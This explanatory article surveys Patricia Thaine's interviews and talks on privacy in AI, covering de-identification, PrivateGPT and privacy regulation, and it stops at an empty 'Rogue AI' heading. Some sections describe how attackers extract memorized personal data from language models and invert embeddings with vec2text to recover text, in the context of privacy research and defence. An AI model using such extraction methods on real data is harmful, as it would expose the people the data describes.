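# Patricia Thaine's interviews, podcasts and conference talks on generative AI privacy

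## Thaine's work and her privacy arguments before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

Patricia Thaine is a computer scientist who works on privacy in software that processes human language. In 2019 she co-founded Private AI, a Toronto company since renamed Limina. Its software finds personal information in text, audio, images and documents, and removes or replaces it. The company is unrelated to the Omaha firm Private.ai and the open-source project privateGPT. Since 2020 she has argued in interviews, podcasts and conference talks that organizations can use AI on sensitive data without exposing the people the data describes. Most of her public appearances came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the core of her argument is older and comes from cryptography.

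Thaine has a commercial interest in her privacy arguments, since Private AI sells a remedy for the problem she describes. Its backers include M12, Microsoft's venture fund. The Canadian development bank BDC led a further funding round in November 2022, according to her speaker biography at MIT Technology Review.

### From speech research to a company

Thaine came to Toronto for graduate study in 2013 and finished a master's degree in 2015, according to the University of Toronto's *Alumna Patricia Thaine turns passion for finding patterns in language into career*. Her interest in privacy began with acoustic forensics, the study of what a recording reveals about the speaker, such as level of education. In 2023 she told the podcast host Brett, in *From Cryptography to Compliance*, that developers can tailor speech recognition better when they know more about the speakers, but that someone has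 to collect those details first. Because the details are so sensitive, she said, engineers cannot get a lot of data that would improve their systems.

Thaine's supervisor mentioned homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. She combined it with language processing in her doctoral research. Her university page lists 2019 papers on extracting speech features from encrypted signals and on running parts of a neural network over encrypted data.

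Thaine first tried to start a company in 2017, with a search tool for encrypted text that would match synonyms as well as identical keywords. She told Brett that a couple of financial institutions took an interest, but she scrapped it because it was not going to scale, and went back to research for a year. She then started Private AI with Pieter Luitjens and put her PhD on hold to run it. The company relied on machine learning that recognizes personal information from context, which by her account only became good enough for the job in 2019.

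### The basic terms

In the sentence "Maria Okafor, 52, of Moncton called about a late parcel," the name is a direct identifier because it points to one person by itself. The age and town are quasi-identifiers, which each fit many people but together fit far fewer. *De-identification 201*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that gender, birthdate and five-digit ZIP code are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

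De-identification is the general term for removing or replacing such details. Thaine described its types in Private AI's *Demystifying De-identification* (2021). Redaction deletes chosen details, such as the name alone, but the remaining details may still identify Okafor. Pseudonymization replaces the name with a stand-in such as PERSON_1, and anyone who holds the key can reverse the change. Anonymization changes the data until nobody can reasonably identify her. The data is then no longer covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018.

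Thaine added her own variant, "natural pseudonymization without linkage". The software generates realistic replacements and keeps no key, so the sentence might become "Ruth Lang, 47, of Regina called about a late parcel." Thaine claims this makes any real detail the software misses hard to tell from the fake ones around it. If every other name in an email has been replaced with a bracketed label, a remaining "Linda" is obviously real.

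### The four pillars

On 1 January 2020 Thaine published a guide to what she then called "perfectly privacy-preserving AI", now available as Private AI's *The Four Pillars of Privacy-Preserving AI* (2020). A short version, *Perfectly Privacy-Preserving AI* (Thaine and Penn, 2020), appeared that February as a workshop paper and poster, written with Gerald Penn, her regular co-author at Toronto. The dblp bibliography's page *PrivateNLP@WSDM 2020* lists the paper as an invited talk and Thaine as one of the editors of the proceedings, so its inclusion is not much of an outside endorsement.

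| Pillar | Guarantee | Techniques in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data privacy | An attacker cannot reconstruct the data used to train the model | Differential privacy, PATE |
| Input privacy | Nobody else, including the model's creator, can see what a user submits | Homomorphic encryption, secure multiparty computation, federated learning |
| Output privacy | Only the user can see the result | The same three |
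| Model privacy | An attacker cannot steal the model | Differential privacy on outputs, homomorphic encryption |

The first three pillars protect the people whose data is at stake. The fourth protects the company that built the model.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that no single record can change the result by much. In the definition on the poster, a randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one element and any set S of possible outputs,

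Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person's record was in the data. In PrivacyLabs' *Privacy Preserving Technologies with Patricia Thaine*, a podcast apparently from 2021, she gave the example of a medical database that still shows smoking causes cancer but no longer shows that a particular person has a rare disease. PATE, the alternative in the table, trains several models on separate portions of the data and treats an answer as safe to share when most of them agree on it.

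Homomorphic encryption protects data while calculations are run on it. Thaine's guide mistakenly says the method allows "non-polynomial operations". The usual schemes allow addition and multiplication, as she told PrivacyLabs, and those produce only polynomials. Neural networks also need functions that are not polynomials, and one of her 2019 papers tried to get around this obstacle.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Hospitals have used it to diagnose genetic disease from pooled genomic data. Federated learning, which Google uses for its phone keyboard, trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the changes to the model. Those changes can reveal what was on the device, so Thaine considers federated learning private only when it is combined with differential privacy and secure multiparty computation.

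For the same reason, she says no single technique covers all four pillars. Suppose a clinic sends encrypted notes to a model in the cloud. Homomorphic encryption hides the notes and the reply from the cloud operator. But if the model's developer trained it on other patients' records, the reply may contain fragments of those records, which the clinic will then decrypt. Differential privacy during training addresses that leak but doesn't hide the clinic's own notes. She therefore lists combinations, the simplest being homomorphic encryption plus differential privacy, and calls perfect privacy a research problem that neither academia nor industry had solved. Homomorphic encryption also takes extra processing time. She told PrivacyLabs that it suits small, very sensitive items such as credit card numbers, where a leak would be bad enough to justify that time.

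### Measuring what a model memorizes

Her evidence for the first pillar is an experiment on memorization, which happens when a model stores particular training examples and can reproduce them in its output. Memorization became a much larger worry with the large language models behind chatbots. In the guide she mistakenly attributes the work to "Carlini and Wagner". The paper is by Nicholas Carlini, Chang Liu, Úlfar Erlingsson, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song, and the poster with Penn cites it correctly as "Carlini et al."

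In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. The model was much smaller than the text, so it could not have stored all of it. But when the researchers typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number.

To measure the effect they insert a random secret, which they call a canary, and compute its exposure:

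exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets, and rank is the true secret's position when all possible secrets are sorted from most to least likely according to the trained model. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 − log₂ 1 = 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − log₂ 1,000, or about 19.9.

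The second figure still indicates a serious risk. An attacker would need about 500 million guesses on average without the model, but only 1,000 with it if the secret is at rank 1,000. The maximum score also depends on the number of possibilities, so a four-digit PIN can never score above 13.3, however thoroughly the model has stored it.

In the actual test, the canary 281265017 ranked first out of the billion. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a casual user who let it complete the sentence would not have seen the secret. High exposure means that a determined attacker can extract a secret, even though ordinary use may not reveal it.

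Thaine pointed out that in a run on 5% of the same news text, exposure peaked when the model performed best on unseen text, which is when a developer would normally stop training. Carlini and colleagues found that common ways of preventing overtraining did not solve the problem. Only differentially private training eliminated it, but this made the model somewhat less useful.

They also reported a more reassuring case, which Thaine left out. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests phrases as people write email, was trained on messages from millions of users. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the researchers' methods to extract it, and very rare secrets left no measurable trace. The small-model experiment shows that a model can memorize a canary after a single insertion, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a system trained on billions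 of word sequences. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), on language models given further training, still use the same exposure formula.

The finding about usefulness bears on Thaine and Penn's claim that privacy and utility are "positive-sum". They argue that privacy methods let researchers work with data that would otherwise be unavailable. The claim is persuasive about access, and the genomic research is a fair example, but it is weaker about accuracy. In her guide, Thaine says that differentially private training makes models generalize better, then concedes a few paragraphs later that differential privacy usually reduces accuracy.

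### From cryptography to de-identification

Near the end of the guide, Thaine names three alternatives that do not yet have "robust mathematical guarantees": secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor), synthetic data and data de-identification. Her company came to sell the last of these. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person, whatever else they already know. De-identification has no such limit, and its strength depends on how many identifiers the software misses and what other information an attacker can combine with the text.

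Her reasons for the move were practical, judging by Datacast's *Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Processing with Patricia Thaine*. Private AI's *Press Coverage* dates this interview to 11 September 2021, while Thaine's university page gives the same day in 2020. The earlier date must be right, because the interview was episode 42 and the podcast directory podm8's *Datacast* places episodes 71 to 73 in September 2021.

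In September 2020, Thaine was describing a suite that combined her two fields by anonymizing data at its source and also encrypting it. She told Datacast that laws such as the GDPR strictly limited the use of data, but the technology for working within them lagged behind. She also saw a "massive gap in the market" because developers with no background in private machine learning had no tools they could use. Customers mainly wanted to pass sensitive datasets between teams and to filter the results of database queries. De-identification was something an ordinary developer could install, though she did not claim here that it protected people better than encryption.

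Thaine defended the strength of anonymization the following June, in Private AI's *Data Anonymization* (2021). She recalls that she had "lived and breathed homomorphic encryption" and thought that anyone who trusted anonymization did not know the facts. She changed her mind after looking into the famous failures. In her view, those datasets had never been anonymous, because their publishers had removed names but left quasi-identifiers. One contained the medical record of Governor William Weld, whom Sweeney identified by his birthdate, sex and ZIP code. Thaine also cites a review of attacks on health data by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, which found only one successful attack on properly anonymized records. That attack identified 2 people in 15,000, or 0.013%, which is below the 0.04% she gives as the acceptable risk under US health privacy rules.

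One weakness of this argument is that anonymization works by definition if every dataset that someone breaks is then said to have been mislabelled. The review helps because it applies an outside standard, although El Emam was also in the privacy business, through a firm that became Private AI's partner in 2023. There is also contrary evidence in TDWI's *Anonymized Data* (2019), which reports an estimate by Rocher and colleagues that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even one that covers only a sample of the population. Thaine could fairly answer that a file with 15 such attributes intact fails her test too. But analysts often want those attributes, and the data becomes less useful as the publisher has to blur or drop more of them.

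Thaine wrote that it takes years of expertise to judge how quasi-identifiers affect risk. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025) similarly argue in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* that companies want a straightforward route to compliance, but anonymization requires case-by-case decisions about whom to protect and to what standard. Their argument supports her point but fits poorly with her claim to PrivacyLabs that Private AI makes privacy "super easy" for developers to build in.

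Her evidence also concerns mostly tables of records, whereas her company works mainly on unstructured data, meaning emails, call transcripts and other material without fixed fields. Thaine acknowledged this difference to PrivacyLabs, saying that the debate over privacy and usefulness had centred on structured data such as drug trials and that very little work had examined the issue in free text. In the same conversation she offered redaction as an alternative to differential privacy in training, arguing that a model cannot memorize what was never in its data. This applies only to details the software catches. Any number it misses goes into training with the rest of the text, and in the experiment she cites, a single sentence was enough for the model to memorize a number.

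## Keeping personal data out of language models, 2023 to 2025

Thaine's subject became easier to explain after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because office workers were now typing customers' details into another company's large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language. On 1 May 2023 her company, Private AI, launched PrivateGPT, which removes personal details from a message before it reaches ChatGPT and puts them back into the reply. The announcement, *Introducing PrivateGPT* (2023), came a few weeks after a bug had shown some ChatGPT users other people's chat histories.

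Thaine set out the technical case for keeping personal data out of language models on the Virtual CISO podcast, published by Pivot Point Security (2023), and in four more appearances over the next fifteen months. In January 2024 she recorded *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning and NLP* for The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast. That spring she appeared on the People & AI podcast, in Armilla AI's *Navigating Privacy in AI with Patricia Thaine* (2024), and on 22 May she spoke in a conference session, MIT Technology Review's *The Often-Overlooked Privacy Problems in AI* (2024). TWIML AI's *Ensuring Privacy for Any LLM with Patricia Thaine* (2025) covered much of the same material. She advised companies to remove personal information from text before it reaches a model, whoever runs the model.

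Typing a name into ChatGPT does not by itself put the name into the model. Thaine said on Pivot Point Security's podcast that the outcome depends on whether the provider stores prompts and later trains on them, which customers have to check in the terms of use. Her stronger warnings are about companies that train models themselves.

### What a fine-tuned model can repeat

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, usually private dataset. Thaine told Armilla AI that a model fine-tuned on personal information will memorize it, and that "it can be spewed out in production". Her main example was Scatter Lab, a South Korean company that had trained a chatbot on billions of conversations between users. According to Rappler (2024), which covered her May talk, she cited an April 2021 report that the chatbot had exposed names, nicknames and home addresses. The case is useful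 because a real product was giving private details to ordinary users. It is unclear from her account whether the chatbot had memorized the details or was looking them up in stored messages, but removing them beforehand would have prevented either.

She also cited research on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Her exposure measure came from earlier work by Nicholas Carlini. In 2021 he and a new group of colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce training text word for word, including people's contact details (*Beyond Disclosure*, 2026). They recovered hundreds of sequences (*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). But GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, whereas Thaine's customers fine-tune on private records.

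A study from Munich comes closer to their situation. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on 26,306 German hospital discharge records to draft follow-up plans. The records contained people's names, which the plans did not need. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) before a name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name.

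With Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 afterwards, though both totals covered only 15 distinct names. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The untuned models had presumably never seen these private records, so some completions must be lucky guesses or names inferred from the surrounding text. The study supports Thaine's advice to remove names that a task doesn't need, but its results are too uneven to justify the words "going to memorize".

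Guessing is the whole subject of Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*. If a prompt contains the name Maria Okafor, a model can often work out her email address without having stored it. The researchers therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt already gave away:

cue = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

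The researchers tested three older multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses when prompted with the text that preceded them in the training data. The prompts revealed an average of 90% of the address in the successful cases, compared with 50% in the failures. When the researchers counted only prompts that revealed less than half of the address, the success rate fell to almost zero.

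That result doesn't carry over to much larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters, could produce the email addresses of 200 employees in the public archive of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They excluded addresses that followed a standard pattern based on the person's name, and the model still produced 31 of the 200. After they trained it further by rewarding correct answers to 1,052 factual questions, none of which contained an email address, it produced 74. It never produced any of the 100 invented addresses they used as a check, so it was recalling addresses rather than making them up.

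The Enron archive is an unusually easy target because it has been public for two decades and probably appears in many training sets. Even so, the experiment shows that Thaine's remedy is incomplete, because a company that removes every personal detail from its own training data can still make a model more likely to reveal details from the original developer's data.

An attacker's success rate also overstates how often ordinary users will see leaked training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. When the researchers prompted the models with the opening of a training document, between 14 and 52 of every 10,000 replies were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from the training data. When the prompts were everyday sentences, at most 3 in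 10,000 were. These figures cover all kinds of text, and personal details would make up only part of it.

Thaine still recommends removing personal details before training. That may not stop every leak. Luo and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nils Lukas and colleagues in which leakage persisted after both scrubbing and differential privacy.

### Reversing embeddings

Thaine also warned about embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages of text. A company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own files usually converts each passage into an embedding, stores the embeddings in a database and retrieves the ones closest to a user's question. Thaine told Armilla AI that many people don't know this conversion can be reversed to recover the personal information in the original text.

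The standard attack on embeddings, vec2text, dates from 2023. An attacker who has stolen an embedding first uses a trained model to guess the text behind it, then runs the guess through the same embedding service and compares the two embeddings. A second model revises the guess to bring them closer together, and the cycle repeats until the match stops improving. In its inventors' best test, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

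Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran the attack on newer commercial services in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five rounds of correction. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
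|---|---|---|
| GTR-base (older open model) | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

The high health figures come from questions on health topics, not patient records, and stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the questions easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names or numbers were recovered. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) looked for sensitive content in Enron emails and reports leakage above 80% for every embedding model it tested.

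The attack also needs less training data than it used to. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier methods needed between 100,000 and 5 million sample texts, while its own needs only a few. A 2026 method called Zero2Text needs none. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), an attacker still needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. But anyone can buy access to a commercial model.

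Later research on embeddings has strengthened Thaine's case, at least for short passages. A company should protect a database of embeddings about as carefully as the documents behind it. Replacing names before making the embeddings also helps, because even a perfect reconstruction of the text would then contain the replacements instead of the real names.

### Why in-house hosting is not enough

Many companies responded to these risks by planning to run a model on their own servers. Thaine told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that it is "very, very untrue" that this takes care of privacy. A company that hosts a model normally fine-tunes it on internal data, and the model then needs the same access controls as that data.

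Suppose a firm trains one assistant on its sales emails and personnel files. Its document system can check who is asking before it opens a personnel file, but the trained model can't, because training has blended both sources into the same set of numbers. A salesperson's question might therefore bring out something from a colleague's file. On Pivot Point Security's podcast, Thaine pointed out that the firm then has to limit the assistant to people who may see everything or build a separate model for each team. She thinks it is easier to remove the sensitive details before training.

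Her argument is sound for fine-tuning, and it applies equally when a cloud provider runs the model in an isolated environment. It is weaker when the model looks up documents as it needs them, because the system can check a user's permissions before each search. Removing personal information also solves only part of the problem. Thaine's own example was a sales team that should not see unpublished research results, which may contain no personal details. In October 2023 Private AI was still working with individual customers on how to recognize confidential business information, because each customer defined it differently.

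Thaine says that companies lose little by removing personal details. She told Armilla AI that much of the value of calls and emails is in the content around the personal information, such as what the customer was complaining about, how they felt and how well the agent handled it. She called the personal details "toxic" and said they stop a model from generalizing. This is convincing for the tasks she lists, since an analyst can tell that a caller is angry without knowing the caller's name. It is much less convincing for a hospital studying how a drug affects patients of different ages, or a bank looking for one fraudster across forty calls. Those analysts need the quasi-identifiers, or at least a consistent stand-in for each person.

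### Finding the details in messy text

All of this depends on software that can find personal information, which Thaine considers the hard part. The traditional tool is a regular expression, a rule that matches a fixed pattern, such as 16 digits in a row for a credit card number. It misses the number if a caller says "four five three two, no sorry, four five three nine" or a scanner reads a zero as the letter O. It also wrongly flags 16-digit parcel numbers. Thaine told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that writing an exception for every such case is impossible, so the software has to use context.

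Personal data is harder to identify when people switch languages mid-sentence or write dates in different ways, as they do even within English. Laws also disagree on what counts as personal information. Thaine gave the example of caste, which she said Indian law treats as personal information and the GDPR does not mention. Her company has to collect examples of about 50 types of personal detail in each of 52 languages, or some 2,600 combinations.

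At the May 2024 conference, Thaine described some unusual cases of personal data, such as card or account numbers written along the edges of insurance documents. In health records, Rappler reported, the software has to detect zodiac signs because US health privacy rules do not allow a de-identified record to show the month of birth. A sign covers about 30 days across two calendar months, so a nurse's note calling a patient a "typical Scorpio" reveals nearly as much as the month itself.

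Thaine also doubts that a general LLM is enough to find personal details. She says it can handle basic examples, but real text soon produces rare cases that take years of data collection to cover. She adds that a special-purpose model can be smaller and cheaper to run. Her company sells such a model, and general models have improved a great deal since she said this in January 2024, so her point about rare cases may be weaker now. Size still matters because a smaller model is easier for a company to run itself, and a company that sends its text to an outside LLM to find the personal details has already disclosed them. Specialist software can fail too. In *Artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, the privacy consultant John D. Cook says he has evaluated products that did an excellent job and others that "flagrantly failed".

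### A customer message in PrivateGPT

In an invented example, a customer writes to a delivery firm: "This is Maria Okafor, 52, in Moncton, account 4471902. I missed the courier on 3 May because I was one of the two people hurt in the bus crash. Can you send the parcel again?" An agent at the firm wants ChatGPT to draft the reply.

PrivateGPT first runs Private AI's detection software on the firm's own systems and replaces each personal detail it finds with a numbered label. The LLM receives roughly "This is NAME_1, AGE_1, in LOCATION_1, account ACCOUNT_1. I missed the courier on DATE_1 because I was one of the two people hurt in the bus crash. Can you send the parcel again?" It drafts an apology addressed to NAME_1 and promises a new delivery in LOCATION_1. This is pseudonymization because the firm keeps a list of what each label stands for. The software uses that list to restore the name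 and town before the agent sees the finished letter.

Private AI's *What is PrivateGPT?* explains that removing personal details from a prompt works because a model seldom needs them to write a good reply. The page's example is less reassuring than the company intended. The user asks for an invitation to Mr Jones to come to an interview, but the model's draft invites the reader to "an interview with" him, so restoring the name would make Jones the interviewer. The page doesn't show that result and instead presents the user's original request as the final output.

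The mention of the bus crash is the bigger problem in the Okafor message. It contains no name, number or place, so a tool that looks for listed types of detail could easily leave it in. But only two people were hurt, and anyone who followed the local news may know who they were.

Users can also let quasi-identifiers through on purpose. If delivery rules differ by province, the agent may switch off the location filter so the model can answer correctly. Private AI's *UI Basic Use* explains that when a user switches off the filter for a type of data, the software sends that data to OpenAI unredacted. OpenAI then receives "Moncton" along with the mention of the crash, which is probably enough to find Okafor with one search.

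Thaine knows this, and told Armilla AI to be very cautious with the word "anonymization" because people often overlook quasi-identifiers such as religion and political affiliation. Her company was less careful in its marketing. In *Unlock the Power of LLMs While Protecting Your Confidential Company Information*, Private AI promises that once the software has removed names, addresses and dates, "there's no risk of disclosure". The Okafor message is a counterexample. Removing a list of entity types cannot guarantee zero risk, but PrivateGPT is still worth using because it greatly reduces what an outside provider receives.

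### Does removing personal details reduce bias?

Thaine told Armilla AI that removing as much personal information as possible, including quasi-identifiers such as religion, location and origin, reduces bias in a model's output. She called this another "cool finding" but gave no figures and did not describe a test. Private AI's *Mitigate ChatGPT Privacy Concerns with PrivateGPT Headless* lists the same benefit, also without data.

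Part of the claim is almost certainly right, since a model that never receives the name Okafor cannot treat the customer differently because of it. The usual objection is that other features of the text act as proxies for what the software removed. A person's vocabulary, hobbies or job may indicate their religion or origin quite reliably.

A made-up example shows how far each side is right. Suppose an LLM sorts complaints and marks 30% of messages containing a certain phrase as low priority, but only 10% of the rest. In one religious group 80% of people use the phrase, and outside it 20% do. The model will mark 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% of the group's messages as low priority and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14% of everyone else's, even if no message states a religion. If the group's members also stated their religion, and this raised their rate by 10 percentage points, redacting it would cut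 the gap from 22 points to 12.

Thaine's finding that bias goes down is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how much the remaining text reveals and has to be measured. She recommended repeated testing on Pivot Point Security's podcast, where she said that the best time to deal with bias is during training and that this can't be done for a model trained on the whole internet. Redaction makes such tests harder because an analyst has to know which messages came from the group to find the 12-point gap. The company would therefore need to keep the religion labels somewhere the model cannot see them.

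## Her views on regulation, copyright and rogue AI, 2023 to 2025

Companies also strip personal details from text because privacy laws require it, and Thaine has usually defended those laws. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast in January 2024, she called the GDPR a "forward-thinking, wishful regulation" because much of the technology for complying with it still did not exist. One of her examples was the access request, in which a person asks a company for all the data it holds about them. A company can look up a customer number in a database, but the customer may appear in years of call recordings and emails too, and finding every mention by hand would overwhelm a firm that gets many requests.

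She thinks the gap did some good. Organizations had piled up data without knowing what was in it. By her account, they began to sort it, and engineers began to build the tools, only once the law required organizations to know what they held. Her company sells such tools, and she says little about what the law costs firms while they wait for better ones.

She expected less from AI-specific laws. She said a ban on public surveillance discourages researchers from working on it, and rules on explaining a model's decisions direct their effort there. For personal data, she foresaw little change outside banned and high-risk uses, because data protection law already covered it. Her forecast has held up well. The EU has since adopted its AI Act and, in June 2026, approved simpler versions of some of the Act's rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial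 intelligence* (2026). But the main European disputes over personal data in AI models have been about the GDPR.

### Fines and deleted models

At the May 2024 conference, Thaine said that companies probably needed the rising cost of data breaches and the threat of losing a model to make them take more care. Rappler quotes her on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, "forcing people to delete" their AI models. In 2021, for instance, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Deletion can hurt a company more than a fine because it loses its product along with the data. But by the time of the conference, the FTC had used this power in only a handful of cases, none of them against a leading chatbot developer.

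Thaine told The Canadian Press that Canada's low privacy fines gave companies little incentive to comply and that having no AI law let them "decide for themselves". The Ottawa Business Journal carried the story in January 2025, though Private AI lists it under 2024 by mistake. Canada's main privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, dates from 2000 and caps fines at C$100,000 per violation. Bill C-27 would have raised the maximum to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was higher, and added rules for AI, but it died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. Thaine expected large companies to follow the strictest rules available, usually the GDPR, and adapt them for other markets.

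The privacy lawyer Antoine Guilmain objected in the same story that Canada was not lawless, since PIPEDA still works and Quebec has a stricter law of its own. Both points can be true, because a law may give regulators enough to work with and still carry penalties too small to deter a large company.

### Consent and scraped data

Thaine sometimes overstates what the GDPR requires. In a June 2023 interview with Help Net Security, *ChatGPT and data protection laws*, she said businesses must obtain consent for all processing of personal data. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. Another is carrying out a contract, so a courier doesn't need a customer's consent to use her address when delivering her parcel. A third is the company's "legitimate interests", provided the person's interests and rights don't outweigh them. Later in the interview, Thaine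 said companies need a valid legal basis, which is closer to the law.

She also told both Help Net Security and Armilla AI that the GDPR protects EU citizens anywhere in the world, but its protection does not depend on citizenship. The regulation covers organizations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A French citizen who shops at a Toronto bakery with only local customers therefore has no GDPR rights against it.

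These mistakes affect her argument about scraped data, meaning text that developers copy in bulk from websites. She told Armilla AI that anyone who trains a model on an EU citizen's scraped address without consent is breaking the GDPR, although she didn't think the courts had dealt with the issue yet. Consent is only one of the legal grounds a developer can use, and European regulators and governments have since argued over whether another, legitimate interests, is enough.

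### What a standard would have to specify

Thaine also complains that the rules are unclear. She said at the conference that regulators disagree about what counts as personal information, so they can't expect anyone to build technology that complies. This is compatible with her praise for the GDPR, because engineers can work towards a requirement they can't yet meet, provided they know what would satisfy it.

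She and Kathrin Gardhouse, a lawyer who was then Private AI's "privacy evangelist", developed the point in *The Urgent Need for Data Minimization Standards* (Cyber Defense Magazine, December 2024). They argue that laws require data minimization without making clear how much a company has to remove, so some companies remove too little and expose people, while others withhold data they could safely share.

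Gardhouse and Thaine's main example of a clearer rule is HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital can either remove a fixed list of identifiers or have an expert confirm that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". They concede that the fixed list leaves gaps. It allows details such as the length of a hospital stay, which can help someone pick out a patient. They also recommend a voluntary international standard, ISO/IEC 27559, because it gives numerical thresholds.

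Their Canadian example shows that risk depends on who can see the data. During the pandemic, federal health bodies used phone location data from Telus and other providers. Canadian law treats information as personal if there is a "serious possibility" that it could identify someone, and the privacy commissioner's investigation found that the data did not meet that threshold. The organizations had scrambled the identifiers more than once, limited and monitored access, and passed on only aggregated figures.

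Canadian guidance also covers how many people must share the same combination of details, known as the cell size. If the minimum were 20, an attacker who knew which cell someone was in would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right person.

Free text has no such guidance. Gardhouse and Thaine point out that there is no accepted standard even for how accurately software must find personal details. A hypothetical example shows why one would be hard to write. If a tool finds 99% of names and misses the rest at random, it has a 0.99⁵ chance, or about 95%, of finding every name in a transcript with five names. About 490 transcripts in 10,000 would therefore still contain a name. With 20 names in each transcript, about 1,800 would. A standard would have to specify whether it measures accuracy by name or by document, and who may read the result.

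Their own suggestion is less helpful. They write that any detection worse than the best on the market raises the risk "intolerably", and they recommend Private AI's software in the same paragraph. This standard would require the same accuracy for a locked research server as for a public website, which contradicts the lesson of their Canadian example.

Legislators may also be leaving data minimization rules vague because industry and consumer advocates would never agree on anything stricter. Aiello (2026), in *Data Minimization's Wolf Problem*, finds such rules in nearly every modern privacy law and describes the two sides fighting over them as bills are drafted. A technical standard wouldn't settle their disagreement.

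### European law since 2024

The same month, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Developers may rely on legitimate interests if their purpose is lawful, the training needs the data and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Regulators can order a developer that breaks these rules to erase the data or even the model.

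The opinion weakens what Thaine said about consent, but it strengthens the legal case for her product. A developer that removes names before training can more easily argue that it used only the data it needed and that little personal data could leak from the model.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymized data can be personal for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. In the case, an EU agency that handles failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular in Spain, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

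By that reasoning, Okafor's message in the PrivateGPT example is still personal data for the delivery firm, because it can reverse the labels, but the message may not be personal data for OpenAI. If the mention of the bus crash gives OpenAI a reasonable way to identify her, the GDPR also applies to OpenAI's handling of the message.

The European Commission tried to write a broader version of this idea into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The EU's data protection authorities objected, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that national governments kept the existing definition when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) adds in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments want the Data Protection Board to give technical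 and legal advice so that everyone applies pseudonymization and anonymization the same way. Gardhouse and Thaine had asked for something similar.

The same text would let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, even without pseudonymizing it, though people could still object. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that this would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, and that the text's safeguards already apply to all processing. The right to object is indeed already in the GDPR.

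None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). If the governments' version passes, companies, including Canadian firms that copy European rules, will have less legal reason to remove personal details before training.

### Rogue AI

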